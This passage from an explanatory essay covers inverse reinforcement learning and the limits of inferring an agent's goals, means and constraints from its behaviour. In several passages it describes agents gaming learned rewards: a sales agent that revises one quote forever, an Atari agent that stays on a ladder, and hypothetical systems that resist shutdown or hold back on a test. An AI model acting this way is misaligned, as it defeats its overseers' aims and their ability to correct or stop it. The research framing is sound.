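| 4.42 | −4.11 | −2.12 |

If V is 0, the assistant likes asking in itself. If V is 2.21, it is indifferent between the two steps and asks only because of what the quota will bring. If V is 4.42, it dislikes asking, perhaps because it doesn't want to bother the administrator, but the quota makes up for that. (The rewards are all negative, but adding the same number to every reward would not change the behavior.) All three accounts predict the same 88 percent. The observer learns that asking is worth about 2 points more than not asking, but not how much of that difference comes from the step itself and how much from what follows.

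Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With 100 states and four actions in each, the reward function has 400 numbers. The policy supplies only three independent numbers per state, or 300 in total, because the four probabilities must add up to 1. That leaves 100 numbers free, one value of V for each state. According to Cao and colleagues, many IRL methods in effect treat V as constant, which amounts to assuming the agent never looks ahead. Observing behavior under the same reward function with two discount rates, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to a constant.

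Skalse and colleagues reached a similar result for Ramachandran and Amir's agent, and for rewards that depend on how an action turns out. Their theorem leaves open potential shaping and also how reward is divided among an action's possible outcomes, as long as the average stays the same. Suppose the administrator grants half of all requests. An assistant that cares about getting the quota, and gains 8 points when a request succeeds and none when it fails, will ask exactly as often as one that cares about having asked, and gains 4 points whatever the answer.

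### Motive or skill

So far the observer has known how the agent gets from its reward function to its actions. An observer who doesn't know this can infer much less about the reward. Suppose a parent plays chess with a child every evening and loses. The parent may be a weak player who wants to win or a strong player who wants the child to win, and both would make the same moves. Evaluators face a similar question when an AI system fails a test, since it may have been unable or unwilling to pass.

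Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, put the problem in general terms. They call whatever turns a reward function into a policy a planner. It includes all of the agent's skills, biases and blunders. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the observed behavior if the planner, given that reward function, produces it. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that every reward function is compatible with every policy, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line: let the planner be one that ignores the reward function and always does what the agent did. For the chess-playing parent, the compatible accounts include these:

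- The parent wants nothing and follows a fixed routine.
- At each turn the parent wants to make exactly the move they make, and never looks ahead.
- At each turn the parent wants to make any move but that one, and always does what they want least.

Someone who tries to help an agent by working out what it wants may serve it badly. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the possible damage as regret, the gap between the most reward the agent could have had and what it gets when the helper acts on its behalf. Drawing on a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, they show that for any policy the helper adopts, some reward function makes the regret at least half its maximum possible value. Behavior alone excludes no reward function, so the helper can't rule that one out.

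An observer can't identify the reward by choosing the simplest account. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. Combining a compatible planner and reward function gives the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. A few extra lines of code turn a program for the policy into any of the accounts in the list above, so those accounts are about as simple as possible. The observer can also take the most reasonable account of the parent, whatever it is, and reverse both the reward function and the planner. The two reversals cancel, so the reversed account predicts the same moves and is hardly any longer. The observer therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish what someone wants from its exact opposite. These proofs assume a programming language in which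 such operations are short, as they are in ordinary ones.

Armstrong and Mindermann go further and argue that the reasonable account is more complex than the silly ones, because it has to specify the strength of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to include the size of each such effect. It would also have to specify which choices count as rational, and people disagree about that across cultures, within cultures, and even with their own earlier judgments.

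This last step is a conjecture and may be wrong. The shortest program that produces a person's behavior may already contain something like goals and a way of pursuing them, in which case the reasonable account would be about as short as its rivals. Even then, the observer would need some other way to choose among them.

People still choose between these accounts, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which they can't have learned from observation alone. One could watch the parent play against adults, but a strong performance would settle the question only for someone who assumes that chess skill doesn't depend on the opponent. Predictive success doesn't replace these assumptions, because all the accounts of the parent predict the moves equally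 well. A later post, *preferences as an instinctive stance*, contrasts looking for someone's preferences with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which treats something as a rational agent in order to predict it. People often ask what someone prefers because they want to satisfy the preference.

The planner problem affects drives much less than values. Every compatible account gives the same policy, so an observer who knows the policy knows how reliably the agent goes for the key and which obstacles it will get around. If a drive is just a stable tendency to seek a result, the observer then knows nearly everything about it, at least within one environment. But to claim that the parent wants to win, the observer has to separate motive from skill. Drives lose this advantage if having one also requires wanting something, because an agent that follows a fixed routine may want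 nothing.

### A slightly wrong model of the agent

In practice, observers assume some planner and hope it is close enough. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask whether a mostly accurate model of the agent gives a mostly accurate reward function, or whether a slight error in the model can cause a large error in the reward. They think no realistic model of human behavior will be entirely free of error. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward and better models reduced them. They also cite Freedman and colleagues, who found that a mistake about which options the agent had can sometimes be catastrophic.

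Suppose the assistant is thrifty, but its documentation is out of date and describes extra quota as free, so it asks for more on every job. By the administrator's calculation, ten requests multiply the odds of either rival explanation over thrift by about 400 million. The calculation allows for mistakes but treats them as independent, when all ten have the same cause. More data therefore makes the administrator more confident in the wrong explanation, though the administrator is still right that the assistant seeks computing power.

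An error about discounting can be just as misleading. The formal work described so far assumes exponential discounting, in which each further step of delay reduces a reward by the same proportion. Behavioral research suggests that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. In its simplest form, a reward *t* steps later counts for 1/(1 + t) of its full amount. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of someone thinking of joining a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefits that follow have a reward of 30. Beforehand, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home for 0. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is now better.

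Someone who acts on each preference as it arises may buy a gym membership and never exercise. An observer who assumes exponential discounting and good planning has to explain why this person joined before going home, when they could have gone straight home. The observer can only conclude that the person doesn't mind paying for memberships, and perhaps enjoys it, and that they don't think exercise is worth the trouble, even though they joined in order to exercise.

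Knowing that the person discounts hyperbolically would not solve the problem either. Skalse and Abate show that when an agent discounts non-exponentially, inverse reinforcement learning generally can't recover enough of the reward function to identify the correct optimal policy. Someone acting on the gym member's behalf might therefore be unable to work out the best course from behavior.

### When the ambiguity does no harm

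Many of these ambiguities don't matter for a particular use. According to Skalse and colleagues, an ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data gives the same answer to the user's question. Suppose an engineer watches someone get through the locked door and wants a robot to do the same. Reward A and reward B both produce a robot that fetches the key and goes in, so the engineer doesn't need to know which is correct. For nearly every data source that Skalse and colleagues examined, the ambiguity is harmless to someone who wants an optimal policy for the environment where they collected the data. The main exception is a set of error-free comparisons between pairs of outcomes. These show what the agent prefers but not by how much, and the strength of a preference matters when an action might have several different outcomes.

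This reply works for imitation, but it depends on the environment staying the same. If somebody unlocks the door, the engineer's robot may keep fetching a key it no longer needs. Economists call a version of this problem the Lucas critique, which Cao and colleagues cite. People choose the best response to their circumstances, so a pattern in their past behavior may not hold after a policy changes. Predicting what they will do next requires knowing what they want.

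The ambiguity from exact potential shaping is less of a worry, because the optimal policies stay the same even when the environment changes, as long as the discount rate doesn't change. If the engineer installs reward B in a robot with a different discount rate, 0.99, and the locked door is 12 steps from the key, the robot would gain 9 points for taking the key and lose about 11.2 on the way to the door, so it would leave the key. With reward A, the same robot would fetch it.

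Skalse and Abate point out that the preferences inferred through IRL need to be the true ones if the goal is to understand an agent, but not if the goal is to imitate it. Anyone who wants to know whether an AI system values what its developers value therefore needs the true preferences.

### Reward functions recovered from language models

Two papers from October 2025, both led from Imperial College London, apply IRL to language models whose training goal the researchers already knew. In each, the researchers trained copies of small models to produce less toxic text. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which normally rewards outputs that people prefer, but here an automatic toxicity classifier supplied the rewards. The researchers then tried to recover the classifier's standard by comparing text from the trained copies with text from the originals.

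Both papers treat each response as a single decision, with the prompt as the state, the response as the action, and no later states. This setup removes much of the ambiguity, because an observer doesn't have to guess E[V(s′)] and so can't confuse a reward for the response with a reward for what it leads to. The remaining uncertainty is mainly about which features of the text matter, and how much.

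Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, tested models from the Pythia, SmolLM and Llama families, with between 70 million and 8 billion parameters. They had each version of a model write short continuations of prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 99,000 text openings. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of numerical features of the text, and that the trained copy's continuation usually scores higher. Bayesian inference then gave them a range of plausible weights instead of a single estimate. The recovered reward function ranked the trained copy's continuation higher in 75 percent of pairs for Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters, and in 77 percent for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In a separate test on helpfulness, the figure was about 73 percent for both.

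Bou and colleagues measured the remaining ambiguity with the log-determinant of the covariance matrix, which is lower when the plausible weights occupy less space. For Llama-3.2-1B, it was −897 after five rounds of processing the data, each starting from the beliefs the previous round produced, and −196 after a single round. Accuracy was about the same, at 75.2 percent and 76.0 percent.

The drop in ambiguity is less impressive than it looks. Llama-3.2-1B represents text with 2,048 numbers, and if each has its own weight, a fall of 701 means that the variance of a typical weight fell by about 29 percent. In exact Bayesian inference, dividing the same data into rounds doesn't change the final beliefs, so if both procedures used the same pairs, the extra certainty must come from the approximations and not from evidence. A narrower range of weights also isn't necessarily closer to the truth,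 because the calculation assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of these features.

Bou and colleagues also report that their uncertainty about the reward rose with a response's distance from the training data, with a correlation of 0.989. This is close to automatic when the reward is a weighted sum of features, because uncertainty in the weights matters more when the features are large. In a more demanding test, they added irrelevant keywords to some prompts and tried to detect the affected responses. The uncertainty measure scored 0.86 to 0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, while the toxicity classifier did little better than chance.

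The paper's best evidence comes from retraining the original model with the recovered reward function. From the second round on, this reduced toxicity about as much as the classifier had. The reward function from the first round did much worse. The model learned to avoid toxic words by breaking off into fragments such as "Edit. And", which that function did not penalize. The pairs contained little evidence about such text, just as the record of the locked door contained none about entering without the key.

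Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, tried to reduce the ambiguity by concentrating on the hardest comparisons. Their method, failure-aware IRL, finds pairs of responses that the current reward function gets wrong or scores almost equally. It then trains a separate correction on those pairs with a stricter requirement, such as a larger winning margin for the better response. They used four models with 135 million to 410 million parameters, and 20,000 pairs for each.

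Patel and colleagues prove that stricter requirements leave fewer acceptable reward functions. That is true of any added requirement, and it doesn't guarantee that the correct reward function is among those that remain. When the reward is a weighted sum, requiring a larger margin may not rule out any preferences. Doubling all the weights doubles every margin, so scaling up a reward function that fails the requirement can make it pass without changing its preferences.

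The experiments are more informative, because Patel and colleagues measured prediction and accuracy about the reward separately. For prediction they used the F1 score, a standard measure of how well a classifier finds the right cases without false alarms. For the reward itself they used STARC, which measures the distance between the recovered and true scores after removing differences of scale and starting point. The results for Pythia-410M include these:

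| Method | F1 score (higher is better) | STARC distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL, maximum margin | 0.747 | 0.686 |
| Standard IRL, maximum entropy | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Failure-aware, maximum entropy, failures found using the true labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| Failure-aware, maximum entropy, failures found without labels | 0.802 | 0.822 |

The version that worked without labels was the best classifier, but it was further from the true reward than either standard method. Patel and colleagues write that it also had the lowest STARC distance, but in their own figures the lowest distance belongs to a version that had access to the true labels, which someone auditing an unfamiliar system wouldn't have. As with the key and the door, success at predicting choices didn't show that the method had found the reward function behind them.

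For some purposes the recovered reward was still good enough. A model that Patel and colleagues retrained with reward functions from failure-aware IRL produced toxic text about 6 percent of the time, compared with about 9 percent for standard IRL and 4 percent for the true reward. They acknowledge that the recovered reward is specific to detoxification and may miss the model's broader preferences. It describes what one round of training changed, on prompts chosen to reveal that change. Both papers also treat a response as a single decision with nothing after it, so neither could have shown whether a model was doing something for its own sake or as a step toward something else.

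## How reward learning mistakes means for ends

An agent's choices depend on both what it gets from them directly and what it expects to happen afterward. A program that learns rewards from those choices can therefore mistake a means for an end. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of Alice, whose AI assistant learns her tastes by watching what she picks. Offered ice cream or vegetables, Alice picks vegetables. She may enjoy them more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. Her tendency to choose vegetables is equally plain in both cases, but the assistant should cook them more often if she enjoys them and look for a healthier ice cream if she eats them for her health.

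### What people count when they compare

Reward learning often starts from comparisons. A person sees two short paths, such as two clips of a robot at work, and says which is better. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose that people score each path like this:

score = reward along the way + V(last state)

V is the future reward the person expects, perhaps wrongly, from the state where the path stops. The probability of choosing path A over path B is σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). This probability is 50 percent when the scores are equal and 88 percent when A's score is 2 points higher.

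A common method of reward learning, which Christiano and colleagues popularized in 2017, assumes that people choosing between paths add up only the rewards along each path and ignore what could come after it. The method then looks for the rewards that make people's choices most probable.

Suppose Alice gets 2 points of pleasure from ice cream and −1 from vegetables, and expects vegetables to improve her health by 5 points later. She scores the vegetables at 4 and the ice cream at 2, so she picks vegetables 88 percent of the time. The common method infers that she enjoys vegetables 2 points more than ice cream, but she enjoys them 3 points less. If a shop starts selling ice cream that is just as healthy, Alice will score it at 7 and choose it over vegetables 95 percent of the time, but her assistant will keep serving vegetables.

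People probably need some such forecast to judge partial paths. In one of Marklund and Van Roy's examples, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly, and each step has a reward of −1. One path takes a single step into a dead end, and the other takes two steps toward the treasure. The dead end has the higher total reward, −1 compared with −2, but hardly anyone who knew the map would choose it. There is also some evidence from practice, because Christiano and colleagues found that their learned reward functions included credit for rewards still to come.

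### The quote that never becomes a sale

This error can turn out badly, even though rewarding an agent for making progress might seem harmless or useful. Marklund and colleagues show this with a three-state example with rewards of 0, −1 and M, where M is large. Imagine an automated sales agent that spends most of its time searching for a customer, which earns nothing. When it finds one, it prepares a quote, which loses it 1 point, and then makes the sale, which earns M. After a sale, it starts searching again.

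At each step the agent can move on or stay where it is, except that a sale always leads back to searching. An agent that tries to move on from searching succeeds with probability ε. Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. If the agent always tries to move on, a search takes 100 steps on average, so a full round takes 102 steps and earns 99 points, or 0.97 per step, which is the most any policy can earn. The worst policy is to find a customer and then revise the quote forever, which earns −1 per step.

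Now suppose a learned reward function is correct except that it gives the middle state M/20, or 5 points, because customers with quotes tend to become buyers.

| What the agent does | True reward per step | Learned reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Searches, quotes, sells and repeats | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Searches forever | 0 | 0 |
| Revises one quote forever | −1 | 5 |

An agent that maximizes the learned reward will find one customer and never finish the quote. Making the sale would earn it 100 points but send it back to a long search, while leaving the quote unfinished earns it 5 points at every step. In general, the agent stays in the middle state if that state gives more than εM/(1 + ε) per step and searching still gives 0. With these numbers the threshold is 0.99 points, less than 1 percent of the reward for a sale. A reward of M/20 is enough whenever ε is below 1/19.

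The learner correctly inferred that people steer toward the middle state, but it treated that state as their goal when it was only a means to one. The agent it trained now pursues the middle state for its own sake.

### What the theorems prove

Marklund and colleagues say that a learned reward function r̂ conflates reward with expected future reward if, after rescaling, it is a mixture of the two:

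c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV

Here r is the true reward, c is a positive number, k is any constant, and β is the degree of conflation, which is greater than 0 and at most 1. V is calculated for an agent that acts optimally, with rewards measured relative to the best achievable average. In the sales example, compared with searching, V is 97.1 points higher for quoting and 99.0 points higher for selling. These figures are close because quoting is only one step away from a sale.

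Theorem 1 shows that in this three-state example, for any minimum degree of conflation β above zero, every policy that maximizes r̂ earns a true average of −1, the worst possible, if M is large enough and ε is small enough. The proof shows that an M above 9/β² and an ε below β/3 are sufficient. For a mixture with 10 percent V, that means an M above 900 and an ε below 1/30. These bounds are stricter than necessary. When M is 100 and ε is 0.01, a mixture with just over 2 percent V is enough to keep the agent at its quote.

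Theorem 2 explains the conflation by showing that, under certain conditions, the learned reward equals V plus a constant. The theorem applies to any environment with finitely many states and actions. It assumes that people choose according to Marklund and Van Roy's model and that the learner uses the common method, has unlimited data and can give each state any reward. Each comparison must show two single steps from the same state, and together the comparisons must link all the states, directly or through others.

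In the proof, both paths start in the same state, so that state's reward cancels, and the person's choice depends only on V in the two states where the paths end. The learner can reproduce those choices only by making the difference between the two states' rewards equal to the difference in V. This happens even when V is inaccurate, so the learner also turns people's mistaken forecasts into rewards. If Alice wrongly believed that vegetables cured colds, her assistant would treat the value she expected from the cure as extra enjoyment of vegetables.

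Combining the two results gives a third theorem. When the sales agent's learned reward is V itself, a sale needs to be worth only slightly more than 1 point for the agent to get stuck. Longer paths reduce the problem because they contain more real reward, so the learner recovers some blend of reward and V.

In the earlier corridor with the key and the locked door, points for taking the key did no such harm because the shaped reward subtracted them as the agent moved on. A learner that has mistaken V for reward adds V at every step without subtracting it later.

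### How far the example reaches

The disaster depends on two features of the environment. The agent can't visit the high-reward state often, and it can linger in a state with low reward but good prospects. If the sales agent could stay in the selling state and earn 100 points at every step, giving it 5 points for quoting would make no difference. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem in many environments with both features, but they have no general theorem, and they think their definition of conflation is too strict to hold exactly in real settings.

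Marklund and colleagues cite a suggestive case from a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent must cross a ladder to get a key, which it needs to complete the level. According to Marklund and colleagues, completing the level ends the game and any chance of further reward, but the agent can stand on the ladder for any length of time. The trained agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

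*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a small grid where an agent should water tomatoes. The true reward function gives reward only for the first visit to each tomato. A reward function learned from preferences gave reward whenever the agent was on a tomato square, so the agent stayed on one. The paper treats this as confusion between means and ends, but the learner could simply have failed to learn that a second visit waters nothing.

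A reward learning mistake could look like one of the drives that worry safety researchers. Suppose people want an AI system to shut down, and the learned reward function gives it some credit for each step toward shutting down. The system may then keep running so that it can keep taking those steps. It would be pursuing a distorted version of the instruction to stop, but an observer who saw it avoiding shutdown might well conclude that it needed more time for some other goal, as Omohundro's chess robot would.

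The obvious remedy is to estimate V along with the reward. Marklund and Van Roy tested a learner that does this, using two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One of them wrongly believed that the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side, so the two often chose differently. The learner recovered the same reward function from both, although it took about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning is faster if the paths being compared always end in the same state, because V then cancels out.

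This doesn't contradict Cao and colleagues' proof that an observer can assign any numbers to V and still find a reward function that fits, because the simulated people compared paths with different starting points and the learner assumed that reward depended only on the state. An agent's ordinary behavior never includes such comparisons, since the agent chooses only among paths that start where it is. The simulated people also followed the model exactly, which real people won't. Marklund and colleagues suspect that separating means from ends perfectly may be too difficult, and in their example all the harm comes from a small amount of remaining confusion between the two.

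### Values and the things that accompany them

A learner can also assign value to something that merely accompanies what a person values. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models do this when they predict people's choices. In each trial, the model read up to 40 choices that a user had made between two AI tools. In one trial, the user always chose a tool that avoids harm and gives frequent feedback over one that corrects past errors and gives little feedback. The final question swapped the feedback styles, so the model had to predict whether the user would choose the tool that avoids harm or the one that gives frequent feedback.

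The benchmark combines 11 values with 20 surface features. Six of the values are moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as fidelity and justice, and five come from Schwartz's theory of basic values, such as tradition and benevolence. Crowdworkers helped select surface features that people see as shallow, with neither side clearly better. Ashkinaze and colleagues asked nine models from the Gemini 2.0, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 families about 12,000 questions each.

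The models followed the value only 30 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. GPT-4.1 mini had the lowest rate, at 23 percent, and Gemini 2.0 Flash the highest, at 40 percent. In three of five pairs, the larger version of a model did worse than the smaller one. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the overall rate to 25 percent, apparently because their reasoning focused on the surface features. Telling them to follow the user's underlying values raised the overall rate only to 33 percent.

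The number of examples made almost no difference, as one should expect, because every example fits both explanations equally well and even 40 can't distinguish them. The 30 percent rate therefore measures which explanation the models default to when the evidence is tied, and Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the value isn't always the reasonable answer. Ambiguity is a weaker excuse for the result with explicit instructions, since those models had been told what to look for. In a separate test, the researchers named the value that the user preferred, and models then picked the matching option 95 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent for people. The models' difficulty seems to lie in working out the value from the choices. It is unclear whether people would find that easier, because the researchers tested them only with the value named.

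All nine models date from April 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones. The models also predicted a user's choices from a prompt and weren't trained on those choices. Feedback style isn't a means to avoiding harm in the way that a quote is a means to a sale, so the benchmark is better evidence of a general preference for visible patterns than of confusion between means and ends.

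### Guaranteeing the outcome

An experimenter who controls the agent's circumstances can break such ties. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds a definition of intention on this idea. An agent intended to cause an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent with that outcome guaranteed. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, Bob would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. He would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so the car's destruction was a side effect.

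This definition counts means as well as ends. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that collects beans, runs an espresso machine and resists being switched off, all in order to fetch coffee. By their definition, it intends every step. We can find out which steps are only means by guaranteeing the coffee. If the robot then leaves the beans alone and lets someone switch it off, it wanted the beans and wanted to stay on only for the sake of the coffee. Similarly, Alice's assistant could offer her ice cream that is as healthy as vegetables. The administrator could have a colleague deliver the sales analysis and see whether the first assistant still asks for quota.

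The test is better at identifying means than ends. A robot that still resists being switched off may value staying on for its own sake, or it may have a second errand that nobody thought of. Agents can also have several reasons at once. Ward and colleagues give the example of a donor who wants to help people, look good and get a tax deduction, where no single reason would be enough. Guaranteeing the deduction might not stop the donations, since the other two reasons together could still justify them. The formal definition therefore uses the smallest set of outcomes that would change the decision if they were all guaranteed. Ten possible outcomes can be combined into 1,023 sets, and Ward and colleagues concede that checking every set is infeasible in practice.

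In the video game CoinRun, an agent trained on levels with the coin always at the far right kept running to the end even when researchers placed the coin directly in front of it. Getting the coin therefore could not alone have been its reason for running right. An agent trained with coins in varied places did change course. When a user asked GPT-4 whether to chew aspirin for a suspected heart attack, it told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, which suggests that it had been trying to get the user medical attention.

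To run the test, an observer must fix the outcome whatever the agent does, make sure the agent knows it is guaranteed, and keep everything else that matters to the agent the same. The last requirement is difficult to meet when the observer can only intervene by adding a sentence to a prompt. For example, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user claimed to know already how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had wanted to teach the user to make explosives. More plausibly, the added sentence drew its attention to what the text was about, or made it give more weight to avoiding harm. For some goals, such as completing a project that will take decades, the observer can't even fix the outcome.

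The agent must also respond sensibly to the change. Ward and colleagues prove that their behavioral test agrees with the agent's real reasons if the agent acts optimally under every intervention and departs from its alternative only when it gains from it. An agent that asks for quota out of habit fails this condition because it would keep asking after the analysis was finished. The observer might then wrongly conclude that it wanted quota as an end.

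Experimenters can instead leave the goal in place and make the means useless, as the benchmark *Instrumental Choices* (2026) does with a shortcut in one condition. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, where they asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to reach a goal square in a small maze. When a locked door blocked the way, the model picked up the key in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, it picked up the key in 17 percent of runs. The drop is good evidence that it mostly pursued the key as a means. The remaining 17 percent is harder to interpret. Three-quarters of the model's wrong moves in the maze without a door were toward the key, so the key did attract it. But the instructions explained what keys and doors were, which may have been enough to suggest that the key mattered.

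## Why constraints leave little trace until they cost something

If the assistant had a rule against taking other teams' allowances, the rule left no trace in the log, because the administrator granted the request. To learn about an agent's limits from its behavior, an observer has to see it in situations where keeping to them means giving something up.

### A skipper with a private limit

Suppose a skipper sells fish for $1,000 a ton. Catching x tons in a day costs 100x² dollars, because each extra ton takes the boat farther from port. In hundreds of dollars, the day's profit is

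10x − x²

At a catch of x tons, catching more fish adds profit at a rate of 10 − 2x, which falls to zero at 5 tons. A skipper who cares only about profit therefore catches 5 tons and makes $2,500.

Now suppose the skipper worries about fish stocks and has a private limit on each day's catch. If the limit is 8 tons, the skipper still catches 5, and an observer could watch a thousand such days without learning that the limit exists. If the limit is 3 tons, the skipper stops at 3 and makes $2,100, so keeping to the limit costs $400 a day.

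An observer who knows the price and the costs can tell that something is holding this skipper back, but it might not be a limit. Another skipper might have no limit but dislike killing fish enough to count every ton as a $400 loss. That skipper maximizes 6x − x² and also stops at 3 tons.

Lagrange multipliers show how the two cases are related. To find the best catch under a limit L, one subtracts a charge of λ for each ton above the limit:

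10x − x² − λ(x − L)

The solution must meet four conditions, known as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions:

- the catch is the best one given the charge, so 10 − 2x − λ = 0;
- the catch doesn't exceed L;
- λ isn't negative;
- λ is zero unless the catch equals L.

With a limit of 8 tons, the catch is 5 and λ is 0. With a limit of 3, the catch is 3 and λ is 4, or $400 a ton. The multiplier is the fee per ton that would lead a skipper without a limit to catch the same amount. It is also roughly the profit per extra ton that the skipper would gain from a slightly looser limit. Raising the limit from 3 tons to 3.1 would add $39 to the day's profit, or $390 a ton.

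### Rule or price

The skipper with a limit of 3 and the one who dislikes killing fish behave the same way at $1,000 a ton, but respond differently when the price changes.

| Skipper | Catch at $600 a ton | At $1,000 | At $1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about profit | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Has a limit of 8 tons | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Has a limit of 3 tons | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Counts each ton as a $400 loss | 1 | 3 | 5 |

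The dislike counts for $400 a ton whatever the price of fish, but the multiplier on the 3-ton limit rises with that price, from zero at $600 to $400 at $1,000 and $800 at $1,400. A rule therefore acts like a charge per ton that rises just enough to remove the gain from breaking it. The 8-ton limit would start to affect the catch only if fish sold for more than $1,600.

Some kinds of dislike can look like a rule even when the price changes. Suppose a skipper doesn't mind catching the first three tons but counts each ton after that as a loss of $1,000. This skipper would catch three tons at all three prices in the table, and would catch more only if the price rose above $1,600.

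*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example with two routes. The shorter one is worth 10 points but passes through a certain spot, and the longer one is worth 9. An agent that always takes the longer route may have a rule against the spot, or it may incur a penalty of more than 1 point for passing through. If the penalty is 1.5 points and the longer route's value later drops to 8, the agent will switch to the shorter route, which is worth 8.5 after the penalty. An agent with a rule will not switch. The original choices show only that any penalty is more than 1 point. Widening the gap between the routes raises that lower bound if the agent still takes the longer one, but no finite gap can prove that the agent would do the same at a larger gap.

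### What a binding limit hides

So far the observer has known how much the skipper values a ton of fish, but not the limit. Suppose instead that the observer knows the limit and the costs, but not how much the skipper values a ton. If a ton is worth w hundred dollars to the skipper, the catch in tons is w/2 or the limit, whichever is smaller. If the skipper catches 5 tons under a limit of 8, a ton must be worth $1,000. If the skipper catches 3 tons under a limit of 3, a ton must be worth at least $600, but the observer can't tell how much more. One day's catch can therefore reveal how much the skipper values a ton or what the limit is, but not both.

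Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove general results of this kind for an observer who knows the constraints and wants to recover the reward. Their constraints cap the expected total of some cost, with later costs discounted. An agent can exceed such a cap on some occasions if it makes up for it on others, like a skipper who allows 3 tons a day on average over a season. They also assume that the agent gets a bonus for varied choices, like the one in Cao and colleagues' work, or something mathematically similar. If the caps leave some room to maneuver, the constrained agent then behaves exactly like an unconstrained agent whose reward is

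reward(s, a) − ξ · cost(s, a)

where ξ is the multiplier on the cap. With several caps, one subtracts a term for each.

Random variation doesn't help the observer, because if catches vary in the way these models assume, a skipper with an average limit of 3 tons and one with a $400 dislike will show the same spread of catches around 3 tons. A strict daily limit would be easier to spot, since a skipper who had one would never exceed 3 tons, while a skipper with the dislike would exceed it on about half of all days.

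Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also work out which rewards fit a constrained agent's behavior. In their example, an agent chooses between two actions worth 0 and 2 points. Without a constraint, it would choose the better one 88 percent of the time, but a constraint caps this at 75 percent. An observer who ignores the cap will infer that the better action is worth only ln 3 (about 1.10) points more. An observer who knows about the cap can infer only that the difference is at least 1.10 points, because any stronger preference would produce the same 75 percent.

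In general, each binding constraint, unlike a slack one, adds a way to change the reward without changing the behavior, on top of the ambiguity from potential shaping. The observer can add any positive multiple of the constraint's cost function to the reward, which means assuming that the agent likes the restricted thing more than it seemed to.

This matters when someone uses the inferred reward elsewhere. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study agents that give every action some probability. They prove that all the rewards that fit such an agent's behavior predict the same behavior under every possible cap, and in every slightly different environment, only if the observer has recovered the true reward up to a constant. The observer can't do this if there is more than one state and they consider every reward function, but they can if they rule out enough reward functions beforehand.

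The test used a grid of 36 squares. The expert got 0.5 points on each of two squares and could spend only about 2 percent of its time in each of two restricted areas. All the learners saw the expert's exact behavior. The table shows how far each learner fell short of the best possible score, which includes the bonus for variety.

| Learner | Limits in force | Limits lifted |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the limits, allows reward on any square | 0.010 | 0.59 |
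| Knows the limits, allows reward on any square | under 0.0001 | 0.0017 |
| Knows the limits and that only border squares have rewards | under 0.0001 | under 0.0001 |

The learner that ignored the limits could only model the expert's detours as preferences. This made little difference until the experimenters lifted the limits, when its error grew nearly sixtyfold.

### One decision, many objectives

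Operations researchers study a related problem called inverse optimization, in which they know a decision-maker's constraints and infer the objective from the decisions. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi, 2026) shows that when the problem is linear, a single decision is usually not enough to determine the objective.

For example, suppose a skipper's hold carries 4 tons, a quota allows 3 tons of cod, and the only other fish is herring. Suppose also that costs don't matter and every ton of a given fish is worth the same amount. The skipper comes home with 3 tons of cod and 1 of herring, which is the best catch for anyone who values cod at least as much as herring and doesn't mind having herring. The catch would be the same whether cod was worth 10 percent more than herring or ten times as much, and it would be the same on another trip tomorrow.

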